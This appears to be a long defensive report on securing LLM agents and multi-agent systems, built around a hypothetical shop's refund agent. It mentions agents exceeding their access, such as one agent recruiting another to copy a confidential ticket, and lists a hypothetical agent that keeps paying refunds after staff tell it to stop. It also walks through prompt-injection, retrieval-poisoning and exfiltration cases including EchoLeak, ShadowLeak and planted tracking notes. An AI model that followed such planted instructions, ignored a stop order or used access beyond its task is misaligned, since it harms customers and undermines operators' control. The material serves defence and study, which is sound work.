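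Assuming that attempts are independent can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If each of 100 attempts has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the attacker sends the same text every time to a model that always responds to it in the same way, because either every copy works or none does. It rises to 100% if the attacker sends 100 different texts and exactly one of them works, even if the attacker doesn't know which.

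The expected number of successes is 100 × 1% = 1 in each of these cases. The shop can therefore estimate its average loss without knowing how the attempts depend on each other, as long as 1% is the right rate and each success costs about the same. It does need to know how they depend on each other to estimate its chance of getting through the year without an incident. The 1% rate may also rise, because a poisoned memory can make later attacks easier.

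### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. It describes six ways to design an application so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a consequential action.

In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of several actions the developer has defined, such as showing a link to the customer's last order. It never reads the action's results, so an instruction hidden in an order record can't affect it. It also can't respond to anything in the record, so the pattern is poorly suited to handling complaints.

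A plan-then-execute agent, like the plug-in system ACE, makes its plan before it reads any results. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. An instruction in a calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can still change the email's content.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and may return only a restricted answer. For example, if an agent has to find invoices, each model answers yes or no for one file, and another step collects the matching files. A malicious file can cause its model to wrongly classify it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats other files.

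The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model to plan and call tools and a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read untrusted text. The privileged model never reads that text. If the quarantined model extracts an email address, for example, ordinary software stores the address in a variable. The privileged model can then output an instruction to send a message to the address in that variable without reading it.

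Code-then-execute extends this by having the privileged model write a complete program, including the calls to quarantined models. The program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle more than a fixed list of actions can.

Context minimisation is a defence against hostile users. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the model into a discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The software then removes the customer's message from the context, and the model writes an answer from the query's result, so the attempted persuasion can't influence the quoted price.

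Like ACE, these patterns can still let false information through, for example when a quarantined model summarizes a dishonest email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend combining patterns and adding narrow permissions, strict output formats and isolated environments for running code.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, applies the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on where data may go. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes its main parts. For the refund agent, the trusted request would be the shop's standing instruction, and the customer's email would be untrusted data.

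1. The planning model reads the shop's instruction but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, identifies the complaint, finds the order and handles each permitted type of complaint.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. It attaches labels, called capabilities, that record where the text came from and who may read it.
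3. A quarantined model extracts an order number and picks one of the permitted complaint types. It can't call tools or send instructions back to the planner. The interpreter stores its answers with labels that show they came from the email.
4. The interpreter finds the order and takes the price from the shop's database.
5. Before paying the refund, the interpreter sends the proposed call, its arguments and their labels to a policy. The policy allows the call only if the amount came from the database and the order belongs to the sender's account. Otherwise it denies the call.
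6. Before the reply goes out, another check prevents the program from sending data to anyone whom the labels don't permit to read it.

An attacker who writes "refund 900 euros" now achieves nothing, because the amount doesn't come from the email. But the attacker can still claim that an intact lamp arrived broken. CaMeL can't detect that lie, and an employee couldn't either without seeing the lamp or a photo of it.

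Checking the labels for the data's origin and permitted readers can block leaks that ordinary isolation can't. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if an isolated program has permission to send email, an injected instruction can still use a plausible email to leak data. The same paper criticises the use of Python because some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. Someone must also write the policies, and a mistake in one could let a harmful call through.

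*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. However, AgentDojo's tasks suit CaMeL's design particularly well.

### When the data has to shape the plan

Like ACE, CaMeL has trouble when an agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its initial plan.

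Their own test has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning, and the average task takes about 7 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The data also contains helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page that tells the user to log in first, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds will fail these tasks.

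None of the nine defences compared on GPT-4o performed well enough for real use. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan made the agent much less useful. Some filters reduced task completion almost to zero because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Simple measures, such as repeating the user's request after each tool call, kept the agent more useful but didn't protect it well.

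AgentDyn probably overstates the loss for many applications, because it includes only tasks that require replanning. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might write better plans. But the objection does apply to the refund agent.

A planner may be able to prepare for many possibilities without seeing the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) tests this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes a program with many branches, such as one for handling a cookie banner. A quarantined model looks at the screen, and its answer selects a branch, but it can't add one. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

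On OSWorld, a test of realistic computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Performance improved with stronger planners and with several independent attempts at a plan. Extra attempts are less useful when the first may already have taken an action such as paying a refund.

Attackers can also target the branches. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, which could lead the agent to click through to an attacker's website. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the agent follows a branch that its planner wrote, but for a false reason. They tested defences that compare several sources of information about the screen, and describe these defences as probabilistic. The guarantee therefore covers which actions are possible, but not which of them the agent chooses.

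Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead recommend building agents for specific applications rather than general-purpose ones. They argue that an email assistant rarely needs to let outside text determine the sequence of its actions. The shop could take this approach by listing a dozen common complaints and sending everything else to an employee. This would probably work well for broken lamps and late parcels. No such short list exists for a coding agent that has to follow unfamiliar installation instructions, so its users will have to accept more risk or do more of the work themselves.

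### Human approval and approval fatigue

Asking an employee to approve each action is often an easy solution for rare actions, but frequent requests cause the same fatigue as they do with isolated plug-ins. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that users stop reading confirmations they find annoying, and that even a careful reviewer can miss an attack. An email can contain data encoded in invisible characters, and a harmful command can look harmless to a non-programmer.

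Suppose the refund agent handles 200 emails a day and takes three actions on each. If an employee has to approve all 600 actions and spends ten seconds on each, the work takes 100 minutes, and ten seconds is too short to check an order. If code requests approval only for refunds above 50 euros and emails to unfamiliar addresses, there might be 15 requests a day. The employee could spend two minutes on each and finish in half an hour. An attacker might respond by requesting many refunds of 49 euros, so the shop also needs a daily limit on the total amount refunded.

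The approval page should show the employee the order, the price and earlier refunds directly from the shop's database. It shouldn't show only the model's explanation, because an attacker who has influenced the model may also have influenced the explanation. The payment tool should also refuse any large refund without a recorded approval, so that the model can't bypass this step.

A person may carry out an agent's advice without checking it. In March 2026, a Meta employee asked on an internal forum for help with an engineering problem, and an AI agent posted a solution. The employee implemented it, which exposed sensitive user and company data to Meta engineers for two hours. OWASP recommends independent checks and approval for changes that affect who can see data. A program that listed who would gain access could have made the employee much more likely to notice the problem.

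### OWASP's ten agentic risks

OWASP's December 2025 Top 10 for agentic applications covers both attacks and failures that involve no attacker. The examples here apply its entries to the shop.

| Risk | What it could look like at the shop |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An email turns the task of answering a complaint into one of sending out customer data |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its refund tool for an order that doesn't qualify |
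| Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker uses the agent's login to reach staff records |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the courier plug-in contains malicious code |
| Unexpected code execution | An attachment leads the agent to run a script |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false refund rule in the agent's notes affects later customers |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message seems to come from another of the shop's agents |
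| Cascading failures | One wrong stock figure triggers refunds, emails and supplier orders |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | An employee approves a refund because the explanation sounds convincing |
| Rogue agents | The agent keeps paying refunds after an employee tells it to stop |

The entries in OWASP's list overlap, and OWASP applies them loosely. It files the OpenClaw incident under rogue agents, trust exploitation and tool misuse. It also files the Meta data leak under goal hijack, although it doesn't describe anyone hijacking the agent. Developers can still use the list to look for gaps in a design, but counting the incidents under each entry wouldn't show which risk is most common.

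## Complex systems: how attacks pass between components

The refund agent reads customers' emails directly, so the shop knows where hostile text enters and can put its checks there. The shop's complex system is harder to guard because an email passes through several components before the system acts, and the agent that pays the refund may receive only another agent's summary of it.

### One email through the whole system

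When a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken, the router, an agent that sorts incoming mail, marks the email as a complaint. The software fetches passages from the document store that seem relevant. A planning agent reads the email and the passages and divides the work between two worker agents, one for refunds and one for couriers and suppliers. The workers save notes in a memory that all the agents share, and one of them replies to the customer.

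At every step, one party's words influence a component that acts with somebody else's authority:

| Component | Whose words reach it | What it can do in the shop's name |
|---|---|---|
| Router | The customer | Decide which agent gets the case |
| Retrieval | Authors of everything in the store, including customers who wrote old tickets | Present a passage as company knowledge |
| Planning agent | The customer, the passages' authors, the router | Give tasks to the workers |
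| Refund agent | The planning agent, whose text may repeat any of these | Pay money |
| Courier agent | The planning agent, couriers and suppliers | Send email |
| Shared memory | All the agents | Influence later cases |
| Reply | The worker that wrote it | Make promises to the customer |

Suppose the email claims that an employee promised a refund of 900 euros. The planning agent may turn this into the task "pay the promised refund of 900 euros". The refund agent's instructions may well warn it about claims in emails, but it receives this claim as part of a task from the planning agent.

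### How retrieval picks a passage

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) starts long before the customer writes.

1. The software cuts the shop's documents into chunks, often a few hundred words long.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions.
3. When a question arrives, the software turns it into an embedding too and compares it with the stored ones.
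4. The software inserts the k chunks with the highest scores into the context, next to the question.

A common score is the cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the question q and the chunk d point in the same direction, and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the customer's question about her lamp is (1, 0), the shop's returns policy is (0.84, 0.54) and an old support ticket is (0.91, 0.41). All three have a length of about 1, so the policy scores 0.84 and the ticket 0.91.

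Suppose somebody opened that ticket last spring just to get a false rule into the data store: customers can keep damaged lamps and still get a refund. If the software inserts one chunk, the model receives only the false rule. If it inserts two, the model receives both the false rule and the real one, and the scores don't show which one the shop wrote.

The ticket scores higher than the policy because its wording is closer to customers' questions. The shop wrote its policy in phrases like "defective goods", while the attacker wrote the way customers do. The attacker needed no access to the store beyond the ability to open a ticket.

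### Poisoning the document store

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, turned this weakness into the founding experiment on the subject. The attacker picks some target questions and a false answer for each, then adds a few texts to the store. For the store D, the planted texts Γ, and M questions Qᵢ with false answers Rᵢ, the attacker wants the highest value of

(number of questions for which the model, given Qᵢ and the top k texts from D ∪ Γ, answers Rᵢ) / M

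A planted text must rank among the top k texts for its question, and it must lead the model to the false answer once it is in the context. These conditions can conflict, since a text that merely repeats the question would rank high but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

On a standard set of factual questions, planting five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 others produced the false answer 97% of the time. The attacker couldn't read the store, query the model or inspect the retriever. Five competing attacks each succeeded less than 70% of the time.

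The size of the store offers little protection because only the few retrieved texts reach the model, and five planted texts can outnumber the true ones among them. A poisoned text can also state something false in ordinary prose without containing an instruction, so a detector that looks for commands will miss it. Zou and colleagues tried rewording the questions and rejecting texts that a language model rates as improbable, but neither defence was sufficient.

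The 97% figure comes from models that are now old and from questions with short factual answers, such as who runs a company. Questions about a shop's policies are messier, and a newer model might detect that two passages contradict each other. But attackers have also improved. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) needed only one planted document and reported considerably higher success rates than earlier attacks on six popular models. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also limits the attacker to one document per question. *NeuroGenPoisoning* (2025) reports success rates above 90%, but on Llama 2, Vicuna and Gemma models that almost nobody would choose for a new application today. Attackers clearly need fewer documents than before, but their success rate against the strongest current models is much less certain.

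Attackers can often get access to a store easily. *RAGuard* (2026) lists user-generated content, wiki edits and crawled web pages as ways in. The shop's old tickets are user-generated content, as are the customer reviews that some website chatbots read. A planted passage also keeps working after the attacker has left. As *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, it can affect many questions and sessions, whereas a hostile chat message usually affects one conversation.

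A shop should check the assumptions behind any defence against poisoning. *RAGuard* filters retrieved passages, and its tests assume that 5% to 30% of the store is poisoned and that the store contains a correct document. It doesn't address attackers who flood the store with irrelevant documents to crowd out the useful ones. For its most important answers, the shop could more simply keep customers' tickets out of the collection used to answer policy questions. Employees would then lose a quick way to find out how a colleague solved the same problem before, so the shop might keep the tickets in a separate collection for them.

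### Why the most relevant passage may be off limits

A document can also rank high and be accurate but belong to someone else. If the shop's document store contains old support tickets, a question about a broken lamp may retrieve another customer's complaint, including her address.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, describe this as a gap between relevance and authorisation. It affects companies that serve several tenants, meaning customers or departments with separate data, from one shared system. Search by meaning, search by keyword and combinations of the two all estimate how well a document fits a query, and none of them considers who is asking. Secure retrieval needs both conditions:

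retrieved documents = { d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here θ is the minimum relevance, and P is a rule that permits or denies user u access to document d.

A test of the access rule used three fictional departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some overlap in topics. In each of its 300 queries, a user asked for another department's documents. Without the rule, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage, and with the rule none did.

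The first figure is less alarming than it looks because these users were requesting documents they weren't allowed to see, and a search engine without access rules will return them. It doesn't measure how often an honest employee would receive someone else's document by accident. The zero is more informative. Arceo and Narsing also sent 90 queries containing prompt injections. Without the access rule, 62% or 80% of them retrieved forbidden passages, depending on where the software ran, and with the rule none did. The wording of the query couldn't matter because ordinary code removed the forbidden documents before the model received anything.

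This guarantee depends on the login system identifying the user correctly and on every document having the right owner's label. A manipulated device can also skip the check if the user's device selects which search to call, so Arceo and Narsing recommend running the whole loop of model calls and tool calls on the server. In their tests, running the loop there added about 3 seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle at high load. The access check itself added about 19 milliseconds.

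Software that searches first and filters afterwards can also miss passages the user is allowed to see. Arceo and Narsing's software fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then removed the forbidden ones. In a store of 100 passages, it found all the permitted passages it should have found. With 1,000 passages it found 10% of them, and with 50,000 only 0.2%, because other tenants' passages made up nearly all of those it fetched. To the user, the system appears to contain almost no relevant information. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid this problem, so the shop should check for this feature before choosing one.

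Per-user filters also hide some useful information, since the best answer to a question about a flickering lamp may be in another customer's ticket. The shop can have an employee write up the solution without personal details and add it to the data store for everyone. This takes time, but the employee may also notice a planted ticket.

### EchoLeak: an email and the files next to it

Access filters control which documents a user's assistant may read, so they don't help when the user is allowed to read the hostile document. This was the case with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails, chats and files to answer questions.

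Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the account of Aim Labs, the research group that found it:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence and contains instructions for Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about internal matters. The software retrieves the email along with confidential material and puts both in the same context.
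3. The model follows the email's instructions, and its answer includes an image whose web address contains some of the confidential material.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically. The request carries the data to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, but the attack needed a question that caused Copilot to retrieve the email. Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injections, a filter for outside links and a list of permitted sources for images, but the attack got past all three. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that could fetch content from elsewhere, which made that service another confused deputy.

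Copilot read only what the employee could read, so the access rules worked as designed. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports the researchers' complaint that an "underprivileged email" shouldn't be able to relate to privileged data. The email and the data were in the same context, and the model could combine them in its answer.

Aim Labs reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on June 11, so customers didn't have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove certain links and embedded images from incoming external content. Companies can also set Copilot to ignore external emails, according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*. This blocks this route completely, but Copilot then can't answer questions about a supplier's email.

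Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers, so the attack shows only what was possible in a widely used product. Sources disagree about how new it was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Goldman (2025), writing in *Fortune*, describes it more narrowly as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

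The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker could hide instructions in an email for the agent to look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. OpenAI's servers made that request, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have noticed it. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

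Microsoft (2025) describes the company's general defences, without naming EchoLeak, and distinguishes probabilistic defences from deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier, makes an attack less likely to succeed. A deterministic defence can be a rule that blocks a particular route for sending data out of the system, which it does every time, whatever the email says. Microsoft uses both and expects some injections to get through. It also relies on user consent for some actions. For example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user must send it.

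According to Willison, such attacks need access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Giving no single agent all three isn't enough to prevent them if the agents exchange messages freely, because the system as a whole still has all three. In the shop's complex system, the router reads hostile text, the refund agent looks up private orders and the courier agent sends email. Each agent would pass an individual inspection, as would each of the shop's plug-ins.

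### When the instruction comes from a colleague

The planted tracking note that could misdirect the shop's plug-ins can also misdirect a group of agents. The courier agent reads the note and writes to the planning agent, "The courier needs this week's orders for a claim." The planning agent gets the list from the refund agent and passes it to the courier agent, which emails it to the address in the note.

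Only the courier agent read anything from outside the system. The other two received reasonable requests from agents they normally work with, and the summary had dropped the original wording, which a filter might have caught. An agent's instructions to distrust emails and web pages don't cover messages from other agents, which may even appear in its context as if the user had written them.

*Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision to accept or reject an incoming message as a separate part of a multi-agent system, called trust management. It finds that most existing frameworks lack this part and let agents act on messages without verifying them. It also notes that the agents may run on models with different levels of safety training. The shop's router reads more hostile text than any other agent, which is a reason not to give it the cheapest model, even though sorting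 mail is easy.

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lee and Tiwari in which one compromised agent infected others through ordinary messages. The malicious prompt made each agent repeat it in its output, which passed it to the next agent. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), the attacker controls only content that agents at the edge of the system read, and targets a privileged agent several steps away. In the chain version, the content enters at the first of seven agents, and the seventh has the power to act.

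*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) tested how the arrangement of agents affects the spread of toxic text. It injected either toxic or neutral text and compared the downstream effects in chains, trees, networks without loops and networks with many branches. The toxic text had a statistically significant effect in every arrangement. Chains concentrated the exposure, while networks with many branches diluted it, and several injections spread further than one.

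One of its tests used GPT-4o mini, a tree of agents with memory, and 200 matched pairs of runs. The openly measurable effect was small, at 0.039. A second measure, of influence through memories that a toxicity classifier had rated as clean, was 0.049. An operator who checked only for openly toxic text could have concluded that the tree had largely neutralised the problem. The test measured the effects of rude text, so these figures don't predict how often an injected instruction, such as a command to pay money, would survive. They do suggest that scanning shared memory for bad content would miss some of the influence that passes through it.

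*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* borrows a measure from epidemiology, R₀, the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes an unsupported claim. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured 0.86 when the agents formed a ring and 1.21 in a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections. If each rate stayed constant, one false claim in a very large ring would affect

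1 / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 7 agents

in total before dying out. In the scale-free network, each round would affect 21% more agents than the one before until few were left to affect. A control that limited interaction between agents according to how claims were spreading kept R₀ below 1 in every arrangement. These claims were errors and not planted commands, but both travel through the same messages.

The choice of model matters as well as the connections between agents. *ValueFlow* (2026) arranged agents in layers of five, connected each agent to every agent in the next layer, and altered the values expressed in the first layer's input. How easily a single agent changed its answers strongly predicted how far the change spread through the system. Developers could therefore learn something useful by testing agents individually before testing them together.

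None of these experiments shows that adding agents reduces risk. It could in principle, because an attacker's instruction has to survive every handover. If each of six handovers preserves the instruction with probability 0.5, it reaches the end of the chain 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6% of the time, compared with 53% if the probability is 0.9. The dilution in highly branched networks is the closest evidence of a reduction, but it concerns how agents are arranged, not how many there are. Branches also help an attacker if any one of several agents can do the damage.

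### Labels that stay with the data

The tracking-note attack worked because the courier agent rewrote the request without recording where it came from. The system can preserve that information by attaching a provenance label, which records a text's origin, to the text and everything derived from it.

Some labels are only for the model. Microsoft uses Spotlighting, which marks outside text by putting random delimiters around it, inserting a special character between its words or encoding the whole text. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Microsoft classes this as a probabilistic defence, since the model may follow them anyway.

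Information-flow control keeps the labels in ordinary code, as CaMeL does for a single agent. In May 2026, Microsoft added one such system, FIDES, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that every piece of content gets two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for whether it is private. The labels pass automatically through tool calls.

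For the shop, the rules for combining labels could be simple. Text that draws on several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and private if any source is private. Code then checks two rules before a tool runs:

- Untrusted text can't determine the amount or recipient of a payment.
- Private data can't go to an address that came from untrusted text.

The second rule stops the tracking-note attack because the address is untrusted, having come from the note, and the list of orders is private. The rule works however many agents rewrote the request, as long as the label survived each rewrite. The rules might also have stopped EchoLeak, since Copilot's answer combined an outsider's email with private files, and code could have blocked all outside images from loading in such an answer.

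The rules only work if the labels are right from the beginning, and retrieval makes that harder. If the software splits documents by length alone, one chunk can contain the end of the shop's policy and the start of a customer's comment. 8kSec, a security training company, recommends splitting at document and section boundaries so that every chunk has exactly one source. The shop would have to reprocess its stored documents, and some chunks would be inconveniently short or long. Old tickets would still be hard to label because customers and employees wrote them together.

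Labels also tend to spread to so much data that they become useless. The planning agent reads an untrusted email at the start of every case, so everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, including a correct task for the refund agent. If the system enforces its rules strictly, it will never pay a refund. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper behind FIDES, treats this as a trade-off between security and usefulness. It describes ways to hide selected information from the planner so that the planner's context stays trusted, much as CaMeL keeps the email away from its planning model.

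Even then, somebody has to write exceptions. The courier needs the customer's address, which is private, to collect the broken lamp. The shop can let code send an order's address to the courier that delivered the order, using the contact details in the shop's own records. It will need similar exceptions for suppliers, payment disputes and gifts sent to a third person, and each one is a path an attacker may try to use. A shop with a few dozen exceptions can review them in an afternoon, but a large company with hundreds of agents would probably need people to review them almost full-time.

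These labels, like CaMeL's, don't show whether a text is true. If an employee copies a false rule from a forum into the official policy, the system will label it as trusted. The shop may therefore want a second employee to approve changes to the policy collection, though this would slow updates.

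## Complex systems: misconfiguration, credentials and software flaws

If the server that coordinates the shop's agents accepts commands from anyone on the internet, an attacker who finds it could steal customers' data without fooling the model. This could happen even if the shop labels every email correctly.

Systems with many parts are prone to misconfiguration. Software makers want new products to work immediately, so the default settings often allow more than a customer needs. Each team also secures only its own part of the system. The team running the document store may assume that the orchestrating program checks who is requesting a document, while the team running that program assumes the store does. Agents often log in with accounts that have more access than the people using them do.

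### Whose permissions an agent uses

Suppose the shop gives its employees an assistant that answers questions about company data. The assistant logs in to the databases with a service account, which is an account for a program. A clerk may read only orders, but the service account can read much more:

clerk = {orders}

service account = {orders, payroll, logs}

If the databases check only the service account, the clerk's agent is a confused deputy like the order plug-in, and it can reach all three. The system should instead allow only what both the clerk and the service account may read, which is the intersection of the two sets:

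clerk ∩ service account = {orders}

Using the user's permissions alone would give the clerk's agent the same access, but it would give a manager's agent supplier contracts as well as orders and payroll. The shop never meant the assistant to handle contracts, so the intersection leaves them out.

To apply this rule, the software sends the user's identity along with each request, and the database checks both accounts. If one agent hands work to another, the database also requires the second agent to have permission, so access can never grow along the chain. The database log also shows which employee asked for the payroll data, whereas with a shared service account alone, every request looks the same.

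Limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with its user leaves two gaps. If a manager asks about payroll and the agent saves the answer in shared memory, a clerk's question may retrieve it later, so the software has to store the access rule with the answer. The limit also doesn't work for actions the user has no right to take. A customer can't issue herself a refund, so the refund agent needs authority she lacks, and ordinary code has to decide when the agent may use it.

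### Excessive default permissions: Vertex AI

Google's Vertex AI includes a service that runs customers' agents, and Google automatically attaches a service account to each agent. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how much this account could access by default. OWASP dates the research to March 31, 2026.

The researchers built an agent with a tool that retrieved the account's credentials. With those credentials, they could read everything in the customer project's cloud storage from outside the agent, whatever the agent's job was. They could also download restricted software images from Google's side of the service and list others they hadn't known about.

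The researchers demonstrated this in a controlled environment, using a malicious agent they wrote themselves. An attacker would first have to take over an existing agent or persuade a customer to deploy a malicious one. Google also confirmed that the account couldn't alter the production images; changes to them could have endangered other customers.

The credentials' default scopes, which limit the services they can be used for, covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive. An agent also needed a separate permission for each service, which the account didn't have by default, so the intersection of scopes and permissions correctly excluded all three. Unit 42 still objects to the broad scopes because customers couldn't edit them, and a later mistake with the permissions could expose an employee's mailbox.

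Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default account with one that has only the permissions their agent needs. XM Cyber, another security company, reported separate ways for someone with minimal permissions to take over highly privileged Vertex AI service accounts. Google replied that the services were "working as intended". Google has a practical reason for broad defaults, since it can't know in advance which files a customer's agent will need. But a customer who keeps the default gives the agent excessive agency without deciding to.

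### Agents that can recruit one another: ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software for help desks and other office work. In 2025, the security company AppOmni described how agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist platform could recruit one another. Agents on the same channel joined the same team by default and were discoverable, meaning an orchestrating program could choose any of them to help another.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, tested this with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection on throughout. The test involved a user who could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. The user's ticket contained a planted instruction. When an administrator ran an agent that categorises tickets, the instruction caused the system to call a second agent that could change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket,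 where the user could read them.

Unlike the other failures here, this one required somebody to fool a model. The first agent's job was only to read and summarise tickets, so the default settings determined how much damage fooling the model could do. This was a researcher's demonstration, and AppOmni doesn't report an attack on a real customer.

Taking the intersection with the user's permissions wouldn't have stopped it. The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task, and the administrator could read both tickets. The system would also have to limit access to what the task requires:

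administrator ∩ agents ∩ task = {read this ticket, set its category}

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and made its documentation clearer. AppOmni recommends smaller teams of agents, and human supervision for tools that change records or send email. The Hacker News (2025) also lists, as a mitigation, turning off a setting that forces an agent's supervised tools to run without supervision. According to AppOmni, that setting is off by default, so most customers only need to check that it is still off. With smaller teams, however, an agent that gets stuck can no longer get help from agents outside its team.

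### An exposed orchestration server: Flowise

Flowise is an open-source program for building LLM applications and agents by dragging and dropping boxes. One of these boxes connects an application to an MCP server, using settings that the user types in. Flowise ran part of this input as code without checking it, a flaw that did not involve the model. Anyone who could submit those settings could therefore take over the server running Flowise and read its files.

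NIST's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) is the official US record of the flaw, which has the maximum severity score of 10. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Flowise's warning that an attacker needed only an API token, a key for sending requests to the server. Even a token may not always have been necessary. GitLab's *GHSA-6933-jpx5-q87q* (2025), an advisory about a related flaw in the same feature, states that Flowise required no login unless the operator set a username and password.

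Flowise released a fix in September 2025. The security company VulnCheck first detected attackers exploiting the flaw on April 7, 2026. *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* (Paganini, 2026) quotes VulnCheck as saying that the activity came from a single IP address and that 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers were on the public internet.

That range covers all the Flowise servers VulnCheck could find. Some of their operators had presumably installed the fix, so the number of vulnerable servers was probably lower. Neither Paganini nor The Hacker News names a victim. Attacks did occur, but anywhere from a handful to several thousand could have succeeded.

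One update wouldn't have been enough to keep the server secure. Attackers had already exploited two other Flowise flaws, and in May 2026 GitLab's *GHSA-m99r-2hxc-cp3q* (2026) described three ways around the MCP feature's security limits that together let an attacker run commands. Keeping the server off the public internet makes each new fix less urgent, but the shop's employees would then have to connect to the company network to use it from home.

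### A compromised dependency: LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM, the open-source library linked to the Mercor breach, often runs close to an application's keys for its model suppliers, which makes it a valuable target. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) give roughly this sequence:

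1. Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their release process.
2. The compromised scanner exposed a token that could publish new versions of LiteLLM.
3. The attackers used the token to upload their versions straight to PyPI, without going through the normal release process.
4. On users' machines, the malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

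The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who carefully reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI also reports that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and that the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. At the normal rate, that many downloads would take roughly 70 minutes.

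1,700 × 40 minutes = 68,000 normal installs

1,700 × 152 minutes = 258,400 normal installs

The malicious versions were downloaded far more often than the library normally is in 40 minutes, but their downloads are about 46% of the normal total for 152 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is therefore more plausible, unless downloads surged that morning. PyPI itself concludes that 40% to 50% of installs fetched whatever version was newest. Even LiteLLM asks anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. According to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*, PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted both versions by 16:00.

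The number of downloads doesn't show how many companies were affected, since one company's automated systems may install the same library hundreds of times a day. Some companies may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image used pinned dependency versions.

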